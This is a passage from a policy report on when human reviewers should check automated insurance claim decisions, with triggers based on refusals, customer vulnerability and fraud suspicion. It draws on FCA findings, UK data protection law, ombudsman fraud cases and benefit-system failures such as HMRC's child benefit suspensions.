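California also limits delay. An insurer normally has five business days to decide on treatment that has not finished, and no more than 72 hours if waiting could seriously endanger the patient. Both periods begin when the insurer receives the information it reasonably needs and has requested. The law bars it from requesting more than that, to keep it from postponing the deadline. If the insurer cannot decide in time, it must explain in writing what is missing and give an expected decision date.

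A boiler insurer could set a deadline that runs from when the customer first reports the fault, even if documents are missing. If the deadline passes, an employee should look at the claim and decide whether the missing documents are worth waiting for.

Low offers are harder to detect because the customer appears to agree to them. In Digital Insurance, Amy Bach of the consumer group United Policyholders warns that insurers could use data about claimants' finances to find people desperate enough to accept less than they are owed. A person should review any offer below the sum claimed before the insurer sends it, because it is a part-payment even if the customer accepts it.

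### Cost and delay

Insurers' most obvious objection is the cost. US health insurers process more than 5 billion claims a year, according to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, an article from a company that sells to health plans. WSB-TV cites data showing that plans on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces refused 20% of claims in 2023. If all health insurers refused that share, people would have to review a billion refusals a year, which would take about 83 million hours at five minutes each. Most of the health laws require less review, because they cover only certain refusals, usually those based on medical necessity.

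Reviewing all 2,000 of the insurer's proposed refusals at £20 each would cost £40,000, or £4 for every claim it receives. The insurer may be able to afford that, but it would need four times the 500 reviews available in the earlier example. It could avoid some of the work by paying claims worth less than £20, since a review would cost more than the payment, but customers who notice this may start making more small claims.

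Florida's legislative staff called the cost of their state's bill "indeterminate". In IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*, industry representatives argue that AI makes insurers more efficient and that insurers remain legally responsible for claims whether or not they use it. The efficiency argument is stronger, because legal responsibility mainly helps customers who challenge a decision. The article reports that AI can sometimes cut a task from between 30 and 60 minutes to two or three. An insurer that sends refusals to a person still saves that time on the claims it pays, and can use software to prepare the files for the refusals. A rule like Florida's would remove some of the saving, because an employee who must analyse the claim independently cannot just read the software's summary.

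Schwarcz accepts that stronger legal protection could raise premiums, but thinks fairer treatment is worth some extra cost. He rejects the argument that competition will solve the problem, because customers buying a policy know little about how the insurer handles claims. He also observes that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper cover in return for fully automated decisions.

Delay is a weaker objection. Customers who were rightly refused wait longer for an answer, which matters if they need to arrange a repair themselves, but those who were wrongly refused would wait even longer if they had to appeal. The insurer can limit the harm by reviewing heating refusals first.

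### Reviewers who disagree with each other

Insurers can fairly object that people are inconsistent. Odu, who once worked in an insurer's appeals and denials department, recalls staff discussing a case for perhaps 30 seconds before the medical director denied it. Schwarcz cites research in which people working with AI often did worse than AI alone because they dismissed correct results. He also notes that people can trust the machine too much and miss its mistakes.

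Under this rule, though, reviewers see only the claims the software was about to refuse, so their mistakes can't turn a valid payment into a refusal, as could happen if they also reviewed payments. A reviewer who wrongly upholds a refusal leaves the customer no worse off than without the review, apart from the wait, and one who wrongly overturns a refusal makes the insurer pay a claim it didn't owe.

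Inconsistency between reviewers can still be unfair. Two customers with identical claims may get different answers because one reviewer is more generous, and reviewers may favor people who resemble them. The insurer can reduce these differences by writing standards and having two employees decide some of the same cases. It should also avoid paying reviewers to agree with the software. Ron Trozzo of SCA Claim Services, which assesses property damage for insurers, points out in Digital Insurance that a reviewer whose bonus depends on denying claims has a reason to approve the software's refusals.

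### Refusals that need no judgement

Insurers have their best case against human review of every refusal when the policy leaves nothing to decide. If a customer's cover ended a year before the boiler broke, a reviewer can only compare the two dates again. Arizona's earlier draft covered refusals that involved medical judgement. A home insurer could draw a similar line and let software refuse a claim only when no one has to interpret the policy or weigh evidence.

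| Reason for refusal | Does it need judgement? |
|---|---|
| The policy ended a year before the loss | No, if the record of the end date is right |
| The loss is smaller than the excess, the part the customer agreed to pay | No, if nobody disputes the size of the loss |
| The insurer has already paid this claim | Sometimes, because a second leak can look like the first |
| The customer reported the loss too late | Yes, because they may have had a good reason |
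| The customer neglected the boiler | Yes, because someone must weigh the evidence |

Even a refusal for the first reason can be wrong, since the policy may have ended only because the insurer's own system failed to collect a payment. The refusal letter should therefore state the exact fact it relies on, such as the end date, and give the phone number of a person who can correct it. If the customer disputes that fact, the claim should go to an employee at once.

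The insurer should list the exceptions in advance and have a person review refusals made for any other reason. If 800 of the 2,000 refusals qualified as exceptions, reviews would fall to 1,200 and cost £24,000. That saving will tempt managers to add more reasons to the list, so someone outside the claims department should approve each addition.

Schwarcz's argument about fairness counts against exempting any refusal from human review. He contends that an automated refusal harms customers even when it is correct, because nobody listened to them or treated their loss as worth a person's attention. He draws on research into courts, workplaces and police encounters, which found that people care about fair treatment as well as the result. That research is little help in predicting how strongly someone would object to an automated letter about an expired policy. The case for human review is much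 stronger when the customer has something to explain, such as why they reported a burst pipe three weeks late.

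## Using the customer's vulnerability as a trigger

An insurer that sends every refusal to a person still lets software pay some claims and delay others, and either can harm a vulnerable customer. For example, the software might pay £200 in January to an 82-year-old whose heating has failed, and leave the customer in a cold house to find an engineer. No person would review that claim, because it wasn't refused. A trigger based on vulnerability could send such claims to a person, as long as the insurer knows which customers are vulnerable and can review that many claims.

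### A definition that fits half of all adults

The FCA defines vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make them "especially susceptible to harm", particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. It regards vulnerability as a spectrum of risk and groups the causes under four "drivers". The FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), based on interviews with 17,950 people between February and June 2024, estimates how many UK adults each driver affects.

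| Driver | What it covers | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Conditions that severely limit daily activities, and cancer, multiple sclerosis or HIV | 9% |
| Life events | Recent events such as bereavement, job loss or the end of a relationship | 20% |
| Resilience | Little ability to withstand a financial or emotional shock | 26% |
| Capability | Little knowledge of money or confidence with it, or poor skills in areas such as using the internet | 17% |

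49% of adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, down from 52% in 2022. The four shares add up to more than 49% because 37% of these people had characteristics under two or more drivers. Some of the fall may come from a change of method. The FCA no longer had reliable figures for weighting its results by internet use, and it thinks the new survey slightly undercounts people who are not online.

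Old age is a poor proxy for vulnerability. The survey found characteristics of vulnerability in 44% of people aged 75 and over and in 53% of those aged 18 to 24, although the true gap may be smaller because the change of method affects the oldest group most. Income and housing are better indicators, since the share was 73% in households with less than £15,000 a year and 66% among renters. An insurer that used age over 75 as its trigger for review would include many financially comfortable pensioners and miss young tenants with no savings.

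People making a claim are probably more likely than other customers to be vulnerable. The FCA's *Response to Which?’s super-complaint on addressing poor consumer outcomes* (2025), which answers a consumer group's complaint about home and travel insurers, notes that people are often vulnerable or distressed when they claim.

### What is this person vulnerable to?

If half of the customers behind 10,000 claims are vulnerable, 5,000 claims qualify for review, but the hypothetical insurer can review only 500. Reviewing all 5,000 at £20 each would cost £100,000. If the insurer chose 500 at random, the customer with no heating would have the same one-in-ten chance of a review as a recently divorced customer with a broken lamp.

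The insurer can narrow the trigger by asking what harm the customer is vulnerable to in this decision and which part of the decision would cause it. If nobody can identify both, the software can decide without human review.

Customers with low savings are vulnerable to any decision that makes them pay for something essential themselves, even for a fortnight. One in ten people have no cash savings and another 21% have less than £1,000, according to FIN.'s *FCA publishes 2024 Financial Lives survey*. Delaying a boiler claim puts these customers in that position, which delaying a jewellery claim usually doesn't. The reviewer should look for a way to pay part of the claim now or send an engineer.

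**Bereavement.** The claimant may be a relative handling a dead policyholder's affairs, so the customer file won't describe the claimant's circumstances. Repeated requests for documents can harm the relative, as can software that cancels the policy because the premiums have stopped. A person should step in before either happens. A simple payment to a widow can go through without human review.

A customer with poor eyesight usually needs a different format more than a reviewer. Critical Research's *Vulnerability review* (2024), a study for the FCA, describes a blind woman whose financial firms often asked her to read out reference numbers. The firms always adjusted in the end but never remembered to do so the next time. Her phone company switched to larger print as soon as she told it. A human should review the claim if the software is about to rely on something the customer could not see,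 for instance by closing the claim because the customer did not answer a letter in small print.

A customer with cognitive decline may miss a deadline, forget when the boiler was last serviced or give two different accounts of the same leak. Software could treat any of these as neglect or dishonesty. A human reviewer should take over when the decision depends on the customer's memory or on a missed reply, and should check whether someone else has authority to act for the customer.

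A rough count shows how much the question narrows the group of claimants. It uses the survey's figures for low savings and health conditions and assumes that claimants resemble other adults. The 5% for bereavement and the 20% in the last three rows are invented.

| Circumstance | Claims out of 10,000 | Review only if | Claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings | 3,100 | The claim is small and essential (4%) | 124 |
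| Recent bereavement | 500 | The software is about to chase, cancel or close (20%) | 100 |
| Poor eyesight | 90 | The decision relies on something the customer could not see (20%) | 18 |
| Memory problems | 240 | The decision relies on memory or a missed reply (20%) | 48 |

That leaves 290 claims instead of 5,000. The 124 from customers with low savings are already among the 400 small essential claims the insurer reviews under its harm rule, so the trigger adds at most 166 reviews.

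A customer can also be vulnerable in more than one way at once. In one of Critical Research's interviews, a woman called Emily became liable for all the household bills when her partner moved out. She kept applying for credit cards to pay off the debt, and lenders kept refusing her without explaining why or mentioning debt advice. Emily accepted that the refusals may have been right. If they were, a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would have upheld them without helping her with the debt. Reviewers therefore also need permission to offer help when the decision is correct.

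### How a firm finds out

A firm can learn about a customer's circumstances in four ways. The customer may disclose them, an employee may notice them, another organisation may share a record, or software may infer them from the customer's speech, writing or spending.

Disclosure is the most direct sign of vulnerability, but most vulnerable people do not disclose. Critical Research surveyed 1,500 adults in March and April 2024, about 1,000 of them in vulnerable circumstances. According to the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms*, only 42% of the vulnerable group had ever told any financial firm about their circumstances. In the same survey, 19% said a firm had encouraged them to do so, and 22% felt it was necessary. The share who have told a particular insurer before a particular claim must be lower.

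A quarter of the vulnerable group said they felt uncomfortable explaining their situation. Many of these people were embarrassed, did not want different treatment or feared a worse deal, and 19% did not know that the firm could do anything to help. Others see no connection, such as one woman who had told no firm about her heart condition because "it's got nothing to do with them". Credit Connect's *Regulator finds gaps in support for vulnerable customers* reports that people with mental health problems were among the least likely to disclose, which the charity Money and Mental Health has also found in its research.

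Customers who do disclose tend to fare reasonably well. In the same survey, 74% agreed that the firm asked the right questions and 58% said it made changes. But people may be more willing to disclose to firms they already trust, so customers who don't disclose might not get the same response if they did.

Employees can notice signs of vulnerability that a customer would never think to mention, such as confusion about dates, but they need a conversation to do so, and straight-through processing removes it. The FCA's *Delivering good outcomes for customers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025) reports that most firms found it hard to identify vulnerable customers, particularly firms that deal with people mainly online. Among firms offering stockbroking to the public, 49% had not identified any. Since half of all adults count as vulnerable, that result reflects the firms' methods more than their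 customers.

A shared register lets people explain their needs once instead of to every company. But it still depends on people being willing to disclose them, entries can go out of date unnoticed, and it helps only if staff check it. In its work with seven banks and building societies on bereavement and powers of attorney, the FCA found that some call handlers did not check even their own firm's records of a customer's needs.

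Software could search every call and message for signs of vulnerability that employees miss. The FCA lists using AI to help identify potential vulnerability among its examples of good practice, but gives no figures for how often such tools are right. An insurer should ask the supplier for tests on customers like its own, with separate results for each kind of vulnerability, because accuracy depends heavily on how common each kind is.

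Suppose a tool recognises 80% of the people who have a given characteristic and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. Applied to 10,000 claims, it would give these results:

| | Low savings | Memory problems |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who have it | 3,100 | 240 |
| Correct flags | 2,480 | 192 |
| False flags | 690 | 976 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 78% | 16% |

The tool is equally good at both tasks, yet five out of six customers it flags for memory problems have none, and it would miss 48 customers who do have them. An insurer could reasonably use such a flag as a reason to ask a customer about their memory, but not as grounds for recording that they have a memory problem.

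### Health data and the vulnerability marker

A note that a customer has dementia is health data, one of the "special categories" to which data protection law gives extra protection. Under Article 22B of the UK GDPR, a firm may not let software make a significant decision based even partly on such data unless the customer has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it. In the last two cases, the firm must also show a substantial public interest of a kind listed in the legislation.

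The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), part of the draft guidance on automated decisions, sets a high standard for each condition. Consent must be specific and separate from any other consent, and the customer must be able to withdraw it. A firm that relies on the contract must consider whether a less intrusive method would work. An insurer would struggle to pass that test if it could instead ask every claimant whether anyone is without heating.

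The restriction is less of a problem for a trigger than for software that decides claims. Article 22B does not apply if the marker only sends the case to an employee who then makes a real decision. But if the employee merely approves what the software proposed, the insurer has made an automated decision using health data, which is unlawful unless one of the three conditions is met.

Delay creates a similar risk. If a dementia marker makes the software hold a payment until someone can review it, the delay may itself be a significant decision based on health data. It is safer to keep the marker out of the software that assesses claims and read it in a separate step that cannot stop a payment. Even if people make every decision, the insurer still needs a lawful ground for holding health data.

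According to the ICO, a firm also processes special category data if it intends to infer something about a person's health, or treats them differently because of such an inference, however uncertain the inference is. The imaginary tool above would therefore create health data about 976 people with no memory problem. Firms can collect health data without looking for it, too. The ICO gives the example of a fraud system so large that it sometimes picks up information about people's health. A claim form with a free-text box could do the same if a customer writes, "I was in hospital when the boiler failed."

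The insurer's marker should record what the customer needs and leave out the diagnosis wherever possible. Unlike "dementia", "phone before closing a claim" is an instruction a handler can follow, and it reveals less if the wrong person reads it. The law can still apply, since "needs large print" suggests something about a customer's eyesight. It is better to offer everybody the same choices. If any customer can ask for a phone call before the insurer refuses or closes a claim, without giving a reason, the request reveals very little about their health.

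Markers for low savings or bereavement are not normally health data, so Article 22B does not restrict their use, though the rest of data protection law still applies. They also go out of date sooner than health markers. Someone who lost a job last spring may be earning again, so each marker needs a date on which an employee asks the customer whether it still applies.

### What the regulator found in claims

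Since July 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including vulnerable ones. The FCA then surveyed 725 firms about how they treated vulnerable customers and asked 29 how they monitored outcomes. In March 2025 it reported that most of the 29 could not show that they monitored these customers' outcomes effectively and acted on what they found. Many measured their own processes instead, such as whether staff followed procedure on calls.

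In the consumer survey, 44% of vulnerable people reported a negative experience with a financial firm, compared with 33% of others. The FCA nevertheless left its 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers unchanged and added no new requirements, because the organisations it consulted still found the guidance useful, according to its *Firms' treatment of customers in vulnerable circumstances*.

The FCA's *Home and travel claims handling arrangements* (2025) is the most relevant to the boiler claim. It covers 15 home insurers and eight travel insurers. Twenty of the 23 had taken steps to support customers, such as recording vulnerability on a central system, but the FCA did not see enough evidence that all 20 did so consistently and effectively. Some failed to identify vulnerable customers, while others identified them but too often did not flag them on the claims system.

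A vulnerability trigger would not work without a flag on the claim. A call handler may hear that the customer is 82 and has no heating, but if that information stays in the call notes, the software that routes claims cannot use it. The FCA chose mainly complex and expensive claims for its sample of files, so it is hard to tell whether small claims fare better or worse, though they probably get less attention from staff.

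Only 12 of the 23 insurers had enough data to monitor what happened to vulnerable customers. Nine had inadequate data or were still working on it, and two did no specific monitoring. These 11 insurers therefore could not have shown whether a vulnerability trigger helped those customers.

One case in the FCA's reply to Which? shows how human attention can help a vulnerable customer. A member of parliament contacted the regulator about the customer, whose storm claim had been long delayed. After the FCA intervened, the insurer appointed a dedicated claims manager, arranged the repairs and paid compensation, all of which it could have done without the regulator. The FCA also promised to examine how poor practices stop firms from identifying and supporting vulnerable customers, and planned to report in the second or third quarter of 2026.

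The FCA supports the use of AI in its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) for insurance, published in February, but tells firms to monitor consumer outcomes closely and deal with any risks they find. It also planned to assess during the year how insurers use AI in claims. It said it would rely on existing rules where possible, especially the Consumer Duty, instead of writing new ones. The FCA will therefore probably judge claims software by what happens to customers, which is a problem for the 11 insurers without adequate data.

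### Slower service, stigma and missed cases

The most serious objection to this trigger is that it can delay decisions for the customers most harmed by waiting. Vulnerable customers are already more likely to say that firms are slow to answer enquiries (16%, compared with 11% of other customers, in the FCA's research). If a vulnerability marker moves a customer's claim from instant payment to a three-day queue, the customer would have been better off without the marker.

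The insurer can avoid this by never delaying a payment because of the marker. It pays at once, and an employee phones afterwards to ask whether the customer needs anything else. A proposed refusal or stalled claim with the marker moves to the front of the queue. A cash offer in place of a repair needs more care, because the customer may be unable to organise the work. Deloitte's *GI claims handling* warns that cash settlements of complex, higher-value claims may not suit vulnerable customers. The insurer could let the customer choose between the cash and an arranged repair, and bring in an employee if the customer doesn't answer.

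Stigma is harder to remove, since some people will object to any label. Critical Research suggests that firms should explain how disclosure could help and reassure customers that it doesn't lead to worse service. This reassurance is useful only if it is true, so an insurer could promise in writing not to use the marker to set prices or look for fraud, and let only the employees who need the marker see it.

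Profiling can override a customer's choice not to disclose something. One man in the interviews would not tell his bank about his gambling addiction because he assumed it would stop him from gambling, and he did not want to deal with the problem that way. Software that analysed his spending could detect the addiction anyway. That risk, like the risk of low offers to people short of money, is a strong reason not to search spending records for vulnerability just to decide which claims to review. Asking the customer about the heating is cheaper and less intrusive.

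Even a well-designed trigger will miss many vulnerable customers. If 42% of the 5,000 vulnerable claimants had told the insurer about their circumstances, the insurer would still not know about those of the other 2,900. It must not treat the absence of a marker as evidence that a customer can cope, or the trigger will lower those 2,900 claimants' harm grades and leave them worse off.

### An easy route to a person for everyone

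The insurer could instead let any customer easily reach a person, without having to qualify as vulnerable. Customers would not have to disclose an illness, the insurer would not store health data for this purpose, and nobody would be excluded because the insurer wrongly judged that they weren't vulnerable. If 5% of the 10,000 claimants asked for a person and each conversation cost £20, the total would be £10,000, a tenth of the cost of reviewing every vulnerable customer's claim.

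In Critical Research's 20 interviews, people trusted a firm more when they found it easy to "talk to a real person". They had little trust in firms that put them through phone menus, long holds and staff who seemed to read from a script. Their examples tended to come from insurance and pension companies. Twenty interviews cannot show how common such experiences are, but they suggest that a phone number at the bottom of a letter is not an easy way to reach a person if it leads to a menu.

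The phone is also the wrong route for some of the people who most need help. The FCA found that phone customer service had been confusing and difficult, because of their health, for at least 51% of adults with characteristics of vulnerability under all four drivers. The figure was 7% for people with characteristics under one driver and 3% for those with none. Some younger customers and people with social anxiety preferred webchat, while others relied on a local branch. An insurer needs at least one written and one spoken route, each leading to an employee with the authority to change the decision.

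An open route still favours customers who are confident enough to use it. Someone who is exhausted by grief may not call, and someone with dementia may not realise that anything is wrong. The insurer therefore needs to make some of the calls itself, and it can choose whom to call by what has happened on the claim. For example, before the insurer closes a claim for lack of a reply, the employee who looks at it should also phone the customer. That call can reach a customer with memory problems even if the insurer has never recorded or tried to guess that they have them.

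## Using suspicion of fraud as a trigger

The refusal of the £600 laptop claim got a high harm grade because a fraud record can harm an honest customer more than losing the £600. The insurer may also cancel the policy. A fraud flag should therefore be a hard trigger, so that a person reviews the case before the insurer holds a payment, refuses a claim, cancels a policy or records anyone as dishonest.

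### From a flag to a fraud record

A customer accused of fraud can also be asked to repay money they have already received. In a case described by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between UK customers and financial firms, Lloyds concluded that a customer, Mr E, had tried to claim a benefit he knew he was not entitled to. Lloyds cancelled his policy back to its start date, registered him on a fraud database and said it was entitled to recover about £15,000 it had already paid. Mr E complained that Lloyds had acted on suspicion instead of facts.

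The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2023 decision *DRN-4289829* shows how long a weak accusation can last. U K Insurance had accepted Mr K's claim for a stolen car and sent him a cheque. When he asked for a replacement because he had changed his name, the insurer learned of a recent bankruptcy, reviewed the claim and accused him of fraud. It gave eight reasons, including inconsistent times for the theft and his changing account of how many keys he had. It withheld £16,521.62 for over a year and tried to recover a similar sum it had paid his finance company.

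The ombudsman explained that fraud requires the customer to have been untruthful and to have done it to gain something the policy did not entitle them to. A list of discrepancies is unlikely to prove both. She ordered the insurer to pay the claim with interest, add £750 in compensation and remove the fraud record from every database. People investigated Mr K's claim throughout, so human review does little to protect customers if the insurer lets reviewers treat discrepancies as proof of fraud.

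### What the databases require

UK firms share fraud records through databases such as the Insurance Fraud Register, which the insurance industry funds, and the National Fraud Database run by Cifas, a not-for-profit membership organisation. The Insurance Fraud Register's *What is the impact of insurance fraud?* sets out the rules for the register.

| | Insurance Fraud Register | Cifas National Fraud Database |
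|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Fraud is more likely than not | There are reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud |
| Does it take a conviction? | No | No |
| Length of a record | Five years | Up to six years |
| Whom to ask for a correction | The insurer that made the entry | The organisation that ran the check |
| Possible consequences | Special terms, refusal of cover or renewal, trouble getting a loan | Refusal of services, credit or a job |

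Before adding someone to the register, an insurer must be able to show that the person was intentionally dishonest, and must have notified them. The fraud must also have led to one of a set list of outcomes, which includes a conviction but also the insurer's own refusal of the claim. An insurer can therefore meet every condition without a court or any other outside body agreeing that the person was dishonest.

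Cifas sets a lower standard of proof. Its members need "reasonable grounds" to believe that fraud took place, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5854936*, and *DRN-4993723* adds that the evidence must be clear and relevant. Ontario's financial regulator, FSRA, also uses "reasonable grounds" to decide which suspected frauds car insurers must report to it. In the ombudsman's *DRN-3619227*, a customer with a Cifas marker said she had been unable to get credit from other lenders.

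The Insurance Fraud Register's operators say it is not an automated decision-making tool, and they let each insurer decide how to use an entry. But Cifas members notify their customers that firms may decide automatically whether someone poses a fraud risk. One firm's mistake could therefore contribute to another firm's refusal without anyone checking either one.

Many fraud database entries are fair. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5889201* upheld AXA's decision to register a customer who had deliberately supplied a false document to claim a two-year no-claims discount. But an unfair entry can remain even after a customer has successfully challenged it. In the Service's *DRN-5818023*, esure told a customer that it had removed a fraud marker when it had not, and offered £300 for the distress. After clearing a customer, an insurer should search the databases itself and send the customer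 the result.

### How many flagged customers are honest

Suppose 75 of an insurer's 10,000 claims are fraudulent and its detector catches 80% of them, or 60. If the detector also flags 0.4% of the 9,925 honest claims, that adds about 40. Together these are the 100 flagged claims in the earlier example, where 40% of the proposed refusals were wrong because the claims were honest.

The result changes sharply if the detector is slightly worse at recognising honest claims:

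| Honest claims wrongly flagged | Frauds flagged | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1% | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| 3% | 60 | 298 | 17% |

At 3%, five in six of the people flagged are honest, although the detector clears 97% of honest customers. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = b × t ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of claims that are fraudulent, t is the share of frauds the detector catches, and f is the share of honest claims it wrongly flags. Because b is so small, f matters more than anything else in the formula.

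Fraud may be rarer than in this example. Malinga (2026), in *AI helps Discovery Life thwart fraudulent claims*, reports that fraud makes up less than 0.5% of the South African insurer's claims. If 0.5% of claims are fraudulent and the same detector wrongly flags 3% of honest claims, it catches 40 frauds, and 88% of the people it flags are honest. Discovery Life sends its alerts to assessors, who decide whether to investigate.

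A supplier's claim of "97% accuracy" is little help in judging whether a flagged customer has committed fraud. Software that never flagged anyone would be correct on 99.25% of the 10,000 claims. An insurer should ask how many of the last 100 people the system flagged turned out to have committed fraud, and how anyone established that.

The false flags also take up reviewers' time. At 3%, the insurer has 358 flagged claims, which leaves 142 of its 500 reviews for the 400 small essential claims. It can make the detector less sensitive and miss more fraud, or hire more reviewers.

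An insurer that considers only its own finances has little reason to worry about wrongly flagging honest customers. The average fraudulent property claim that UK insurers detected in 2025 was worth £11,400, according to LBC's *Insurance fraudsters ‘eyeing bigger payouts with average bogus claim at £14,300’*. At that value, catching 60 frauds saves £684,000. If an investigation costs £300, that sum would pay for 2,280 investigations, so the insurer could investigate 2,220 honest customers as well as the 60 frauds before it lost money. The saving would be much smaller on claims for laptops and boilers, and the calculation leaves out the harm to honest customers.

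### Four public benefits systems

The best-documented mistakes come from public benefits, where courts, auditors and parliaments have examined what happened.

| System | What raised suspicion | What a person did | People wrongly suspected | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment benefit, 2013–15 | Records that did not match | Nothing, in many cases | 93% of about 22,000 findings that the state reviewed | Penalties of up to four times the sum, seized wages and tax refunds |
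| Dutch childcare benefit, until 2019 | A risk score, or a link to a suspected childcare agency | Checked high-scoring applications without knowing the reasons for the score | About 26,000 parents, on an early official estimate | Demands to repay whole years of benefit |
| UK housing benefit, over three years | A risk score | Investigated the claim | Two-thirds of those flagged | Needless investigations |
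| UK child benefit, 2025 | Flight records | Suspended payment, then asked for evidence | About 14,400 | Sudden loss of income, often for weeks |

A US federal appeals court described the Michigan software in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software compared what unemployed people had reported with other records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. If the person did not answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. Some people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they no longer used. The court relied on the claimants' account of these facts because it was deciding only whether a lawsuit could continue. The state's own review, however, overturned most of the fraud findings.

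The Dutch parliament's inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. Officials had demanded that families repay their entire childcare benefit over small errors in the paperwork, and refused many parents a payment plan because they considered the parents dishonest or grossly negligent. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the risk model used nationality as a factor. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

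The evidence on housing benefit is weaker. *The Future of Claims Management*, a blog post by the claims software seller Claimable, cites a June 2024 Guardian report. The post says that an algorithm flagged more than 200,000 claims as high risk, that two-thirds were legitimate, and that the government spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved nothing. The Guardian's headline, however, gives 200,000 as the number of people wrongly flagged. With the same two-thirds share, that would mean about 300,000 flags in total.

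### The child benefit suspensions

The child benefit case is the most useful of the four because auditors recorded each step. HMRC, which pays the benefit, wanted to find parents who had moved abroad and kept claiming. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the Home Office matched claimants against airline passenger records and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. Both departments knew that the records could not show where anyone lived, because they included people who had booked a flight but never boarded it and left out journeys home by ferry or train.

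In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked tax records for a current UK job, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and found 61% of them ineligible.

HMRC then expanded the scheme in August 2025 and dropped the check on employment. It had planned to use experienced staff, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. The Home Office data also began to cover five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. By October it had suspended payments to 23,794 people. The Public Accounts Committee notes that HMRC did so without notifying them first.

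HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because employees carried out each suspension. But the procedure called for a suspension as soon as an enquiry opened, so employees did not first have to conclude that the family had left the country. People who had travelled to most European countries then received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

HMRC realised something was wrong in mid-October, when calls from claimants rose. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. When it brought back a simpler version of the employment check, it restored 5,327 payments, so it already held the information that would have spared more than a third of the eligible families.

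The number of mistakes has changed since the first reports. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported that payments had resumed for 17,048 people, or 72%. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026) records that HMRC corrected its figures in March. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament in September that about 14,400 people had been eligible and 9,300 (39%) had not. Some of those 9,300 had made an honest mistake. However, HMRC had started to accept confirmation by phone without documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably made eligibility easier to claim.

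The flags were wrong much more often in Northern Ireland than on average. Of the 826 people HMRC investigated there, 744 (90%) were eligible. Many residents fly out of Belfast but come home through Dublin and across the land border, and the flight data did not cover that route. An insurer should therefore check how often its flags are right for different groups of customers, not only on average.

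Child benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child. For a low-income family, losing it even briefly can mean missed rent, debt or a visit to a food bank, according to a critic of the scheme in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

### What carries over to insurers

Insurers also compare records that different organisations collected for different purposes. If a return flight or a service record is missing, the data may simply be incomplete, and the gap may have nothing to do with what the customer did. Insurers can also make the same procedural mistakes, such as stopping payment before asking the customer a question, treating a customer's silence as a sign of guilt, or dropping a check because the staff who could do it are busy.

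Other parts of the harm apply less well to insurance. A benefit is regular income, while most insurance claims are for a single loss, although a policy that replaces lost wages is closer to a benefit. Michigan could seize wages and tax refunds, but a UK insurer has to go to court to recover money from an unwilling customer. Insurance customers can also complain for free to an ombudsman, whose decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it. But an insurer can add a customer to a shared fraud database, which may affect them for longer than a suspended benefit would.

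These cases became famous because they went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often fraud detection fails. Even in the failed expansion, about 39% of HMRC's flags were right, a higher share than an insurer would get with the 1% false-flag rate in the example.

### Investigating without accusing

An insurer first decides whether to investigate a suspicious claim, and later whether the customer was dishonest. A fraud flag is enough evidence to investigate, because asking a shop to confirm a receipt does the customer little harm. Accusing the customer takes much stronger evidence, including evidence of intent.

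| | Opening an inquiry | Making an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | A specific question about the claim | Strong evidence of dishonesty for gain |
| Who may decide | Software or an employee | A trained person who did not run the investigation |
| What the insurer may do | Ask questions and briefly hold the disputed payment | Refuse the claim, cancel the policy, add a database entry |
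| What it tells the customer | What it needs to know | The finding, the evidence and how to challenge it |

Cifas applies a similar separation in its intelligence service, which sends members confidential warnings about possible fraud. Members may use a warning as grounds to investigate but not as the reason to refuse a product or a job. Cifas keeps these warnings for up to 18 months, compared with up to six years for an entry in its main database.

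Australia's financial ombudsman made the same distinction in a case about a damaged Audi. According to Insurance News' *AFCA lets insurer put brake on claim, but overturns fraud finding*, the driver had given contradictory times for the crash and would not identify the friend he had been visiting. The ombudsman let the insurer, QBE, pause the claim until it received more information, but held that QBE had not proved fraud.

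The insurer should also record the specific discrepancy in the file, such as "receipt date differs from shop's record", so that the next employee knows what to check. A note that says only "fraud suspected" will influence everyone who reads it. If the inquiry finds an innocent explanation, the insurer should delete the flag from any data its detector uses. Otherwise the mistaken suspicion will make the customer's next claim look more suspicious.

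### Short holds and part-payments

A hold needs a deadline, because a busy investigator otherwise has no pressing reason to finish. The insurer could allow two working days for essential claims and ten for others, and then pay unless someone outside the investigation records a specific question that remains open. If the question is for the customer, the insurer can pause the deadline until they answer. If the customer has not replied after a phone call, the insurer may close the claim as incomplete, but it should not follow Michigan in recording silence as fraud.

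Most of the benefit can come on the first day, when an employee checks the information the insurer already holds, as HMRC could have checked employment. This check may clear many honest customers before they notice a delay.

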